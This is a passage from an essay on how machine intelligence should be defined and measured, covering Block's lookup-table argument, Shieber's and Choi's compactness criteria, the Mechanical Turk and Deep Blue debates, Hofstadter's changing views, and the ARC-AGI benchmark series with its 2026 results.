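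The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the questioner might type, instead of every sensible reply. If the questioner types half of the characters, the table needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, or 10¹⁵⁰, which is still 10⁷⁰ for every atom. Block suggested limiting the test to Basic English, which has only 850 words, but that doesn't help much either. *GAZP vs. GLUT* puts the number of entries for 20 remarks of ten words each, in Basic English, at 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵. This figure includes nonsensical strings of words, but a questioner could type those.

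The rate of growth matters more than any of these totals. Each character the questioner adds doubles the size of the table, so another 100 characters make it about 10³⁰ times as large.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Daniel Dennett complained in 1985 that philosophers had used Turing's proposal as a pretext for endless argument about imaginary counterexamples. He had made a more specific objection in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the resources a system needs must not multiply with every step of the conversation.

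Block replied that the new clause concedes his point, because it is about how a system produces its replies. He also found the clause ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, some version of the table might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not, since brains may only postpone it too. He also objected that a clause added to exclude one machine may let in another. His example was a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, which he thought could avoid the explosion and still be arguably unintelligent. This is the weakest of his replies, and he later said that his claims about simulating people went too far.

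He said so to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, whose *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) defends a version of Dennett's clause. Shieber argues in three steps that one could tell from a conversation alone that a machine isn't using a table.

The first step is to infer from a machine's answers to a judge's questions how it would handle questions nobody asks. Suppose a machine could cope with fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. If a judge tries 100 of them at random, the chance that the machine copes with more than 75 is below 1 in 500. With 1,000 trials, the chance that it copes with more than 750 is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly cope with at least half of all possible lines of questioning.

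Shieber then considers how large a table would have to be to do that. Covering only half of the possible conversations halves the table, but this saves no more than shortening the conversation by one character, and the table still grows exponentially with the conversation's length.

Shieber's last step is to apply a physical limit on storage. He allows one bit in every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, because storing information more densely would create a black hole. He multiplies this by a generous estimate of the volume of the universe and rounds the result up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. At one bit per character, a table of that size could cover conversations of only about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table could cover only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech.

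*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) recalculates the limit as 37 seconds, or 27 after allowing for the time signals take to cross a store that large. A machine with a one-mile radius, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could hold a conversation for less than six seconds.

These results depend on judges asking unpredictable questions. If a judge keeps to topics the programmers foresaw, a much smaller table will do. Shieber notes that a transcript therefore proves little to anyone except the person who chose the questions. The calculation also rules out only pure memorization. Block suggested that a machine might combine a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's and do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. Shieber says that Block's argument against the Turing test fails, but leaves open whether some other argument succeeds.

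Block answers all such calculations by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in any situation that someone can coherently describe, including a universe with different physics. Similarly, the stopped clock is a counterexample to the definition of knowledge even if no one has ever read the right time from one. Shieber accepts this point.

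Their conclusions are compatible. If premise 3 is true, intelligence does not consist in sensible conversation, but a long and unpredictable conversation could still be excellent evidence of intelligence in anything that fits into this universe. Similarly, Moseley's X-rays reliably identify gold, though giving off those X-rays is not what makes it gold. Someone who wants an explication in Carnap's sense, which has to be useful rather than true by definition, has little reason to worry about a machine larger than the universe.

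### Many replies from a small store

Excluding the table means that replies must not come from a list, but the arithmetic also suggests a positive condition. Anything that can hold a long conversation and fit into the universe must produce a great many apt replies from comparatively little stored information.

Computer scientists who study the resources computations need draw a basic distinction between exponential and polynomial growth. Growth is exponential if each addition to the problem multiplies the resources a method needs, and polynomial if they grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Some critics of Searle have used this distinction against his claim that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. They agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but argue that a compact program could manage with so little storage only if it had representations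 of abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. On this view, two systems could give identical replies and only the one that needed fewer resources would be intelligent. That sounds odd if intelligence is defined as needing few resources, but less odd if needing few resources is a sign that a system has such representations and ways of learning and reasoning.

Humans pass this test easily. A human brain stores very roughly 10¹⁴ bits, and a complete table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 46 characters, or nine words. The same calculation shows that a language model can't contain a complete table, though it could still rely heavily on memorized text.

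Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns compactness into a measure called intelligence density:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here C is the number of bits needed to describe the system S, including everything it stores. N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs, where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Taking the logarithm of N keeps the figure manageable. Choi estimates that the school method of long multiplication takes about 800 bits, including the table of single-digit products. The table below compares this method with systems that only look answers up. Each pair of numbers is counted as a separate output, which slightly overcounts because different pairs can have the same product.

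| System | Store in bits (C) | log₂ N | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored products of one-digit numbers | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Stored products of numbers up to 99 | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Long multiplication, numbers up to 99 | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |
| Block's machine, 100-word conversations | about 10⁴⁰³ | about 1,300 | about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

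As the numbers get longer, the density of a lookup table falls towards zero, while that of long multiplication keeps rising. Choi treats this trend as the real criterion, and the density at any one size as secondary. A system "knows" a subject if the number of its outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length. A simple limit on storage would wrongly exclude a mathematician who had also memorized an enormous table. This criterion would not, because the mathematician, despite having a very low density, could still work out answers that weren't in the table.

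The criterion also needs an idealization, because no real person can multiply numbers of unlimited length. Choi assumes unlimited scratch paper and doesn't count it as part of the system. Block had pointed out that a behaviourist can't make this assumption, since it means separating a system's working memory from the rest of its machinery. Choi can make it because his measure already depends on what is inside the system.

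The measure clearly excludes Block's machine, but it lets in far too much else. A program that types back whatever anyone types to it needs perhaps 500 bits. It has as many independent outputs as there are different things to type, so it counts as knowing its subject by Choi's criterion. Its density is also about 200 billion times what a brain's would be on the same task. Choi regards a low density in any single subject as a consequence of breadth, and he adds up the logarithms for different subjects, but the brain would still need to master some 200 billion subjects of equal size to match the program's density.

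Choi's definition of density doesn't require correct outputs. He says that a system which generalizes widely but gives wrong answers is poorly calibrated, not unintelligent, and he concedes that a source of truly random output technically passes. He relies on a separate standard of correctness for such cases, which might exclude the random source, but the program that repeats its input does its own small task perfectly. Judging its replies inapt requires a definition of a sensible reply, which Block granted to his opponents only for the sake of argument. Compactness can replace the clause "and not from a table", but it doesn't explain "sensible".

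Even when the answers are correct, the measure doesn't separate a person from a routine. Choi's list of systems that know their subject includes a method for adding numbers, a chess engine and the human brain. Most people wouldn't call the adding method intelligent, as Wang noted of ordinary arithmetic programs. To exclude it, the criterion would need another condition, perhaps about the range of tasks a system can handle, which Legg and Hutter's formula rewards, or about how efficiently it learns new skills, which the AI researcher François Chollet has tried to measure.

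## Chess machines, from the Mechanical Turk to Deep Blue

Nobody could build Block's table, but people have argued about actual chess-playing machines since 1770, when Wolfgang von Kempelen showed one to the court in Vienna. A figure known as the Turk sat at a chest of clockwork, moved the pieces with its own hand and played well. Halina writes that the Turk could also start a knight on any square spectators chose and move it so that it visited every square exactly once.

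The engineer Robert Willis saw the Turk several times, and in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* (1821) he argued by elimination that it hid a person. He considered whether the Turk was a true machine, a machine that somebody in the room secretly steered, or a puppet with a player inside. He ruled out a true machine on principle. However ingenious a mechanism is, he wrote, its movements are "necessarily limited and uniform", so it can't respond to the changing circumstances of a game as an intellect, and only an intellect, can. He ruled out secret steering because the exhibitor often wandered too far away for a hidden wire or a magnet to work.

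Willis was right that a player was hidden inside the Turk. According to Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player*, Mouret, a chess player who had worked for the Turk's owner, sold the secret, and a French magazine published it in 1834. The hidden player had a second board inside the chest. When he moved a pointer to a square on it, levers moved the Turk's hand to the matching square above. Willis had guessed instead that the player put an arm inside the figure's arm and watched the game through its waistcoat.

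But Willis's principle was false, because a chess program is a mechanism and it varies its moves to suit the game. He was right to exclude the Turk, but his reason was wrong, and the reason is what goes into the definition. Mouret's story confirmed that a person was inside and didn't support the principle. Anyone who thought it did would have counted adapting moves to a game as a mark of intellect, and every chess program since would have met that criterion.

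Willis also had better evidence. Clockwork can be wound only so far, and it needs rewinding after a certain amount of work. The Turk sometimes made 63 moves on one winding, but the exhibitor sometimes rewound it after three moves, and once after none. Each time, the key seemed to turn the same number of times. Willis concluded that the key drove nothing. He also noticed that the exhibitor always opened the doors in the same order and never showed the wheels moving. These observations would still expose the Turk today, because they depend on how clockwork behaves and not on a supposed limit to what machines can do. Without them, Willis would have been right only by luck.

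*Automaton*, an article in an old edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, turned the principle into a general rule. Its writer had once caught a showman in Scotland faking a figure that could write, and from then on suspected fraud in every automaton that seemed to vary its motions according to circumstances. The suspicion was sensible when applied to travelling showmen, but it doesn't hold for machines in general, since a thermostat responds to changes in temperature without any trickery.

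### Hofstadter's prediction

By the 1970s computers played chess about as well as a good amateur. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "sphexish", speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. He imagined such a program declining a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry" (quoted by Davis in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

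*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* includes extracts from a book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, who traces his prediction to the psychologist and chess champion Eliot Hearst. Strong players recognize types of position, each of which calls for a certain type of plan. Hearst argued that programs without this general ability to perceive patterns and abstract concepts would never match the best humans.

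The evidence about humans was good. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes a 1938 study in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. Masters and grandmasters examined better possibilities than the players just below them, but not more of them. The study shows how people become good at chess, but Hearst drew a conclusion about anything that could become good at it.

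Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, made the same assumption in 1989 but predicted the opposite. He said that if a computer could beat the world champion, it could also "write the best plays" and know everything about history and literature. He thought this was impossible, so he concluded that no computer would beat him.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

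A program of this type works out its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line for things like material and king safety, then plays the move that leads to the best score if both sides continue well. A typical position allows about 40 moves, so two moves by each side lead to about 2.6 million lines of play, and three by each side to about 4 billion.

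Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, puts the speed of each at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and Hoekenga gives an average of 200 million a second for the whole machine. At that rate, searching every possible sequence of three moves by each player would take about 20 seconds, but searching four moves by each would take nine hours. Chess programs therefore skip lines that can't affect their choice. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after 1996 the team also built in much more knowledge of what makes a position good or bad.

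Kasparov had prepared for an opponent that took undefended pieces and had no long-term plan. In the second game of the rematch he offered a pawn, but Deep Blue ignored it and continued its attack. Kasparov resigned in a position that he could have drawn. He later hinted that a person had helped the machine, though Hoekenga reports no real evidence of it. This repeated Willis's inference that a person must be inside because machines don't play like that.

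A year earlier, a similar surprise had led Kasparov to a different conclusion. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he recalls a pawn sacrifice that he thought no computer would ever make, and calls it his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Both times, a computer did something he believed computers couldn't do. He could credit it with intelligence, suspect that a human had intervened, or give up the belief.

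### Chess without thought

Before Deep Blue had won a match, Hofstadter had already stopped believing that chess requires thought. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reprints a New York Times article from February 1996 that quotes him: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, and that Deep Blue showed only that chess can be played without deep thinking.

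Kat Bailey makes the same point more generally in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*. People assumed that great chess needed strong AI, meaning a machine with human-level general intelligence, because humans use many abilities when they play. Weak AI, which handles one narrow task, turned out to be enough. In *How Hard Is Chess*, the computer scientist David Gelernter gives arithmetic as an earlier example. Nobody can do arithmetic without using their mind, he writes, but when a calculator does it, people conclude that arithmetic doesn't need a mind.

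If chess requires thought and Deep Blue plays chess, then Deep Blue thinks. One can either accept that conclusion or reject a premise. The best reason for rejecting the conclusion is how little else Deep Blue could do. Davis points out that it couldn't say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. A player who thought about chess in anything like the human way would find these questions easy.

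The weakness of Hofstadter's reply is that people can give it after any success by a machine. He partly avoided this in the same article by saying that music and literature, which deal with things like mortality, resignation and joy, need more than chess does.

A test of that followed. A program called EMI composed mazurkas in the style of Chopin, and Hofstadter had a pianist play one of them, along with a little-known mazurka by Chopin, to an audience at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. Many of the teachers there thought the program's piece was the real Chopin. Mitchell reports that this terrified Hofstadter. His revised view had made a prediction that could fail, and when it did, he treated the result as a threat to what he believed about the mind. He could instead have said that mazurkas are more mechanical than people had realized.

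### Flying without flapping

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine was too narrow to be intelligent in the full sense. It couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he objected to the usual argument that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves without understanding any of them.

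McDermott objected that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A brain works because billions of neurons perform tiny operations, none of which shows any understanding. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. He is unaware of the comparisons, so the right move just occurs to him and people call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, everyone could see how laboriously it did so, and they would call it blind. A process criterion that excludes blind steps will therefore exclude any system that people understand well enough. McDermott himself judged Deep Blue "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a tremendous amount about a very narrow area.

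He was right that blind steps don't rule out intelligence, but it doesn't follow that every arrangement of them is intelligent, even a little. A critic can accept that neurons understand nothing and still say that Deep Blue's steps were put together the wrong way. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate support that complaint better than the number of moves searched does, because a machine that searched just as blindly might be able to answer them.

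Hofstadter and McDermott used the same comparison to reach different conclusions. Hofstadter said that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Flying stands for playing chess and flapping for thinking in Hofstadter's version, while in McDermott's flying stands for thinking and flapping for the human way of doing it. The comparison doesn't settle which of them is right, because people agree that anything moving through the air under its own power is flying, whatever the method, but they don't agree in the same way about thinking.

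Other defenders of the machine accused its critics of changing their standard for intelligence. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a blog post from 2024, doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said that a person could play chess without being intelligent, and says that everyone changed their view once Deep Blue won. Hofstadter did change his view, and said so. But Searle, who called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" in 1996, had been arguing since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. Showing that critics changed their standard requires comparing what the same people said before and after Deep Blue's win.

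The machine's admirers can also shift the criteria for thinking. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he expected it to search selectively, as people do. Deep Blue relied far more on brute force. Simon admitted he had not foreseen this, but he still said Deep Blue was thinking, because it discarded some useless moves and so differed from humans only in how much it relied on each method. Unless he could say how much selectivity was required, he could loosen his definition of thinking as easily as the critics could tighten theirs.

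### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy was unimpressed by Deep Blue, even though he had defended attributing beliefs to thermostats. He did think that people were unfair to AI. Vardi, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to him the complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". In *Basic Questions*, McCarthy says that programs which perform impressively using only well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent", but he objected that Deep Blue contained so few of those mechanisms.

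Researchers had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published the month after Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

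McCarthy explained that human players look at only a few promising moves and divide the board into regions, such as the king's side and the queen's side, which they analyse somewhat separately. Early programs were selective too, but around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the selective programs sometimes threw out good ones. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped that technique as well, and later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. Champion-level programs needed many millions of times as much computing as a human does, which McCarthy saw as a sign of how little anyone understood intelligence.

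McCarthy also said where the lack of these mechanisms would show, though his criticism could look like one more excuse because it came just after the machine's victory. He predicted that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, while existing types of program would not be able to search deeply. This is a near miss of the kind Winston used, because the rules stay the same and only the width changes. McCarthy made a similar claim about Go, where a player may have up to 361 moves to choose from. At Deep Blue's speed, a complete search of three moves by each side in Go could take about four months.

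Go programs did remain weak for years, and when AlphaGo beat the best players in 2016, it used neural networks that had learned which moves were worth examining. McCarthy was right that a good Go program would have to be selective. He also thought it would have to divide the board into regions. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do this, though its networks may have learned to do something similar. McCarthy's criticism of Deep Blue was therefore progressive in Lakatos's sense, though dividing the board may not have been necessary.

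### Tests that work only for people

McCarthy, McDermott and Hofstadter could all accept that Deep Blue's win showed that great skill at chess can exist without the many other abilities that come with it in people. Any person who can beat Kasparov can also recognize a bishop, hold a conversation and learn a new card game, so nobody needs to check for those abilities separately.

In *What is artificial intelligence?*, McCarthy gives the example of digit span, the longest string of digits that someone can repeat back. In children it correlates well with other intellectual abilities, perhaps because it measures how much information a child can handle at once. Even a very limited computer can repeat an enormous string, but that isn't evidence of its other abilities. The test works for children because their digit span is linked to their other abilities, and someone would have to establish a similar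 link in programs before using the test on them.

A test can also stay valid for one purpose but not for another. Hoekenga notes that a chess player rated 200 points above an opponent will win about 75% of the time. A computer's rating can predict its results in the same way, but unlike a person's rating, it doesn't predict anything outside chess.

A machine's failures are no easier to interpret by human standards than its successes. If a grandmaster suddenly couldn't recognize a chess piece, we would suspect a neurological problem. Deep Blue couldn't recognize one because it had no camera or vision program, so this failure was not evidence of how well it played chess. It did support McDermott's complaint about narrowness, but only because it was one of many things the machine couldn't do.

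In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell asks whether AI's successes in pure mathematics will lead to success in other fields or prove as isolated as Deep Blue's. She also warns that a high score on the bar exam doesn't show that a system can do a lawyer's job. The main reason for dismissing Deep Blue was that it could only play chess. That reason doesn't apply to the language models now solving open problems in mathematics, which can also converse and write software, though their breadth doesn't make every human test valid for them.

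### Hofstadter after 2022

For years Hofstadter thought Deep Blue had revealed something about chess. He wrote in an essay that it had shown chess to be "more mechanical than we had realized", as earlier computers had shown about calculation. This, he wrote, did not threaten his belief that human intelligence is profound and mysterious. He did not expect anything much simpler in design than a brain to produce full human intelligence. By 2014 he was telling researchers at Google that his prediction about chess had been "dead wrong" and that AI's progress terrified him.

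Language models then changed Hofstadter's view of the mind. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said computers had reached a series of goals once thought unreachable, starting with Kasparov's defeat and followed by Go, translation and intelligible answers to difficult questions. He was surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything like deep thinking. He said the human mind is perhaps "not so mysterious and complex" as he had imagined when he wrote his books. Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, found him still frightened, now by today's AI as a whole.

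His fear is not evidence about what these systems are, but he had a reason to change his mind. He had expected fluent language and deep thinking to require something nearly as complicated as a brain, and simpler systems had produced what looked to him like both. He did not say in the interview that Deep Blue had been thinking after all. He could still hold that chess needs no thought, even though he was no longer sure how much complexity thought needs.

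## The ARC puzzles: a test rebuilt each time machines pass it

François Chollet thinks Deep Blue's inability to learn draughts is a good reason not to call it intelligent. He designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, to measure how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. The third version came out in March 2026, and every leading model scored below 1%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under standard conditions, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same conditions, and 100% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

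Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and plans a fourth version for early 2027. The designers want each version to show what machines still lack. But if they rebuild the test whenever machines pass it, it might only measure whatever current machines happen to be bad at.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is not evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by supplying practice. He describes a program that stores the situations it has seen, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. The program hardly generalizes, but with unlimited practice data it could master any video game.

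Skill at chess is a sign of wider abilities in people but not in machines. Chollet thinks this is because people need those abilities to learn the game. For the same reason, he thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse the process of intelligence with its product. A chess program is a product of its engineers' intelligence, but it is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. If he is right, only the ability to learn a broad range of new skills, not any single skill, can show that a machine is intelligent.

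### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \omega\,\theta \cdot \frac{GD}{P+E}$$

Here θ is the level of skill the system reaches at a task, and ω is how much we value that skill. The other three quantities are fractions of the task's solution, meaning the shortest program that performs at that level:

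- P, for priors, is the fraction that the system contains before it starts learning, including whatever its developers built in.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. If it fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, the information counts twice.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction that the system can get neither from its starting state nor from the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

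The full formula also lowers the score of a system whose training only sometimes succeeds.

Suppose a solution is 100 bits long. Two learners start with 20 of the bits, training can supply another 40, and they have to work out the last 40 themselves, so P is 0.2 and GD is 0.4. The first learner absorbs everything at once, which makes E 0.4. The second needs to see everything twice, which makes E 0.8. If both end up fully skilled, and we set ω and θ to 1, the first scores 0.4/0.6, about 0.67, and the second scores 0.4/1.0, which is 0.4. A system that contained the whole solution from the start, like Block's conversation machine, would score zero because it would have nothing left to generalize.

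A system scores higher on Choi's measure if it stores less, and higher on Chollet's if it needs less information to learn. Chollet also rejects the single scale that Legg and Hutter proposed for all possible agents. He thinks two systems can be compared only over a particular range of tasks, and he chooses the tasks that humans can learn.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, accepts that efficient learning is one form of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet could agree, because he presents his definition as useful, not as the only correct one.

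### A puzzle about L-shapes

Nobody can calculate this formula or Legg and Hutter's exactly. Chollet instead made puzzles that need very little prior knowledge and come with only a few examples, so that people and machines would start roughly equal.

*The biggest mistake in AI research*, a blog post by callumhackett, describes one of the puzzles. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The input contains pink squares, some of which form three-square Ls. The output is the same grid with a yellow square added to each L to make a 2 × 2 block. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output. An L can face four ways and appear anywhere in the grid, so the solver has to recognize it as an object with a corner missing rather than copy the positions of the yellow squares.

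The original puzzles use grids of up to 30 × 30 squares and ten colours, and each puzzle comes with about three examples. A solver gets three tries and must colour every square correctly. The puzzles contain no words and require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have more or less from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private so that nobody could write a program for them in advance.

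### Versions one and two

Each of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. Machines did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical paper on the third version of the test, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. The best contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5%.

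In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5%. According to callumhackett, running it on 100 puzzles cost $4,560 per puzzle, and people need about 30 seconds for each. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

callumhackett thinks OpenAI bought this result with brute force, while the Foundation called it a genuine breakthrough. Chollet's formula doesn't support the complaint about cost, because it counts information and ignores computing. He mentions computing only as something that others might add. A system that needs $4,560 to solve a puzzle could therefore still be intelligent by his definition, if it had not already practised on puzzles like it.

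ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles still use grids, but they combine several rules, apply them in sequence or give symbols a meaning. The designers wanted to see how machines reason as problems get more complex, which the short puzzles of the first version didn't show. They tried the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that people could solve, which took about 300 seconds each on average. The best contest entry scored 24% in 2025. Faisal reports that in December 2026 the winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles without internet access, and that three other teams passed 85%.

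By then the designers had decided that neither version isolated the ability to adapt. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the results, so that it has little or no need to adapt when it takes the test. As evidence, the paper quotes Google's Gemini 3 reasoning about a puzzle given as a grid of numbers. Gemini wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC data, but the remark doesn't show how much that raised its score.

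Contest teams openly relied on practice. According to callumhackett, the 2024 winners trained a language model on a large number of invented puzzles, then on variants of each test puzzle, and cut its vocabulary so far that it could do little except ARC. By Chollet's own argument, this system is not intelligent, and nobody would expect it to learn anything else. It still solved more than half of the puzzles, which were supposed to exclude skill gained through practice.

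### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a grid of 64 × 64 squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, or even the aim. The player has to press keys or click on squares, see what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Unlike the earlier puzzles, the games test whether a system can find information and set its own goals.

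Scores depend on the number of actions a model takes. If a typical successful human tester needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished just the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.4%. Google's best model got about that score when the test was released. The harsh formula therefore only partly explains the low scores in March, since the models had made little progress in the games.

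| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Keeping its reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | not reported |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games. The better run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $15 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

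In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game before.

The Foundation has a reason for being strict about such help. In one early test, software written around Claude Opus 4.6 raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The software's developers had seen some of the public games and had presumably built in strategies that suited only certain kinds of game. This is a good argument against specially written strategies, but a weaker one against letting a model remember its own reasoning, which gives it no information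 about the games. The scores below 1% partly reflect the handicap of playing from notes with no memory of writing them, which would probably lower a person's score too.

The software around a model affects its score even in contests where everyone has similar hardware. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53% for a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 75.56% with a version of the same model. Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. His team also compressed the model and trained it further, so the higher score can't be credited to the files alone. Still, anyone who called Qwen unintelligent because of the lower score would be judging only one way of running it.

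### A criterion published in advance

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 denies that the designers are moving the goalposts. Chollet published his definition in 2019, when machines scored about 5%, and for each new version the designers say beforehand what would count as success. The blogger compares this with the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated before anyone had seen it, and calls the series progressive in Lakatos's sense.

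Chollet's 2019 paper contains better evidence for this than the post mentions. In a list of his test's weaknesses, he wrote that real problem solving is interactive, and that a better test would let the solver ask for new examples and score the solver by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that. He described this change five years before o3 passed the first version, so he can't have invented it to avoid calling o3 intelligent.

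One of his claims about machines also fit the results. If practice improves skill without improving adaptability, training language models on more text should not have helped much with ARC, and for about five years it didn't. Scores rose when developers changed the method, first by training models further on each test puzzle and then by having them reason before answering. ARC Prize (2025) says the test showed when reasoning systems arrived.

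Chollet also suggested that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. The specialized contest programs have shown no sign of this ability. Chollet had warned that the claim was speculative and might prove wrong, as earlier hopes for chess had.

The comparison with Neptune is also too generous in one respect. If astronomers had found nothing where they predicted the planet, they would have had reason to doubt their calculation. When a model passes a version of ARC, the designers give up the claim that machines can't do such tasks, but the result doesn't count against their definition of intelligence, so they keep it and look for another gap.

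### Choosing what machines fail

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that they build every version of the test to be easy for humans and hard for AI. Suppose people and a machine can each learn 800 of 1,000 tasks, and 650 of those are the same. They are equally good overall, but a test made from the 150 tasks that only people can learn would give people 100% and the machine 0%, and a test made from the 150 that only the machine can learn would reverse the scores.

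The designers select against machines when they decide what sort of task to build, before they pick individual games. The filters that *ARC-AGI-3* describes then remove games that people can't solve or that random play can. The paper says that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and that this gap is by definition a moving target. The Foundation also looks closely at how models fail, and it analysed 160 runs by two leading models, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

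They have a good reply. They define general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One fair task that people can learn and a machine can't therefore shows that the machine falls short, even if someone went looking for that task, just as people look for counterexamples to any definition. But then the score doesn't show how far the machine falls short. In the imaginary case above, the machine gets 0% although it can learn 800 of the 1,000 tasks.

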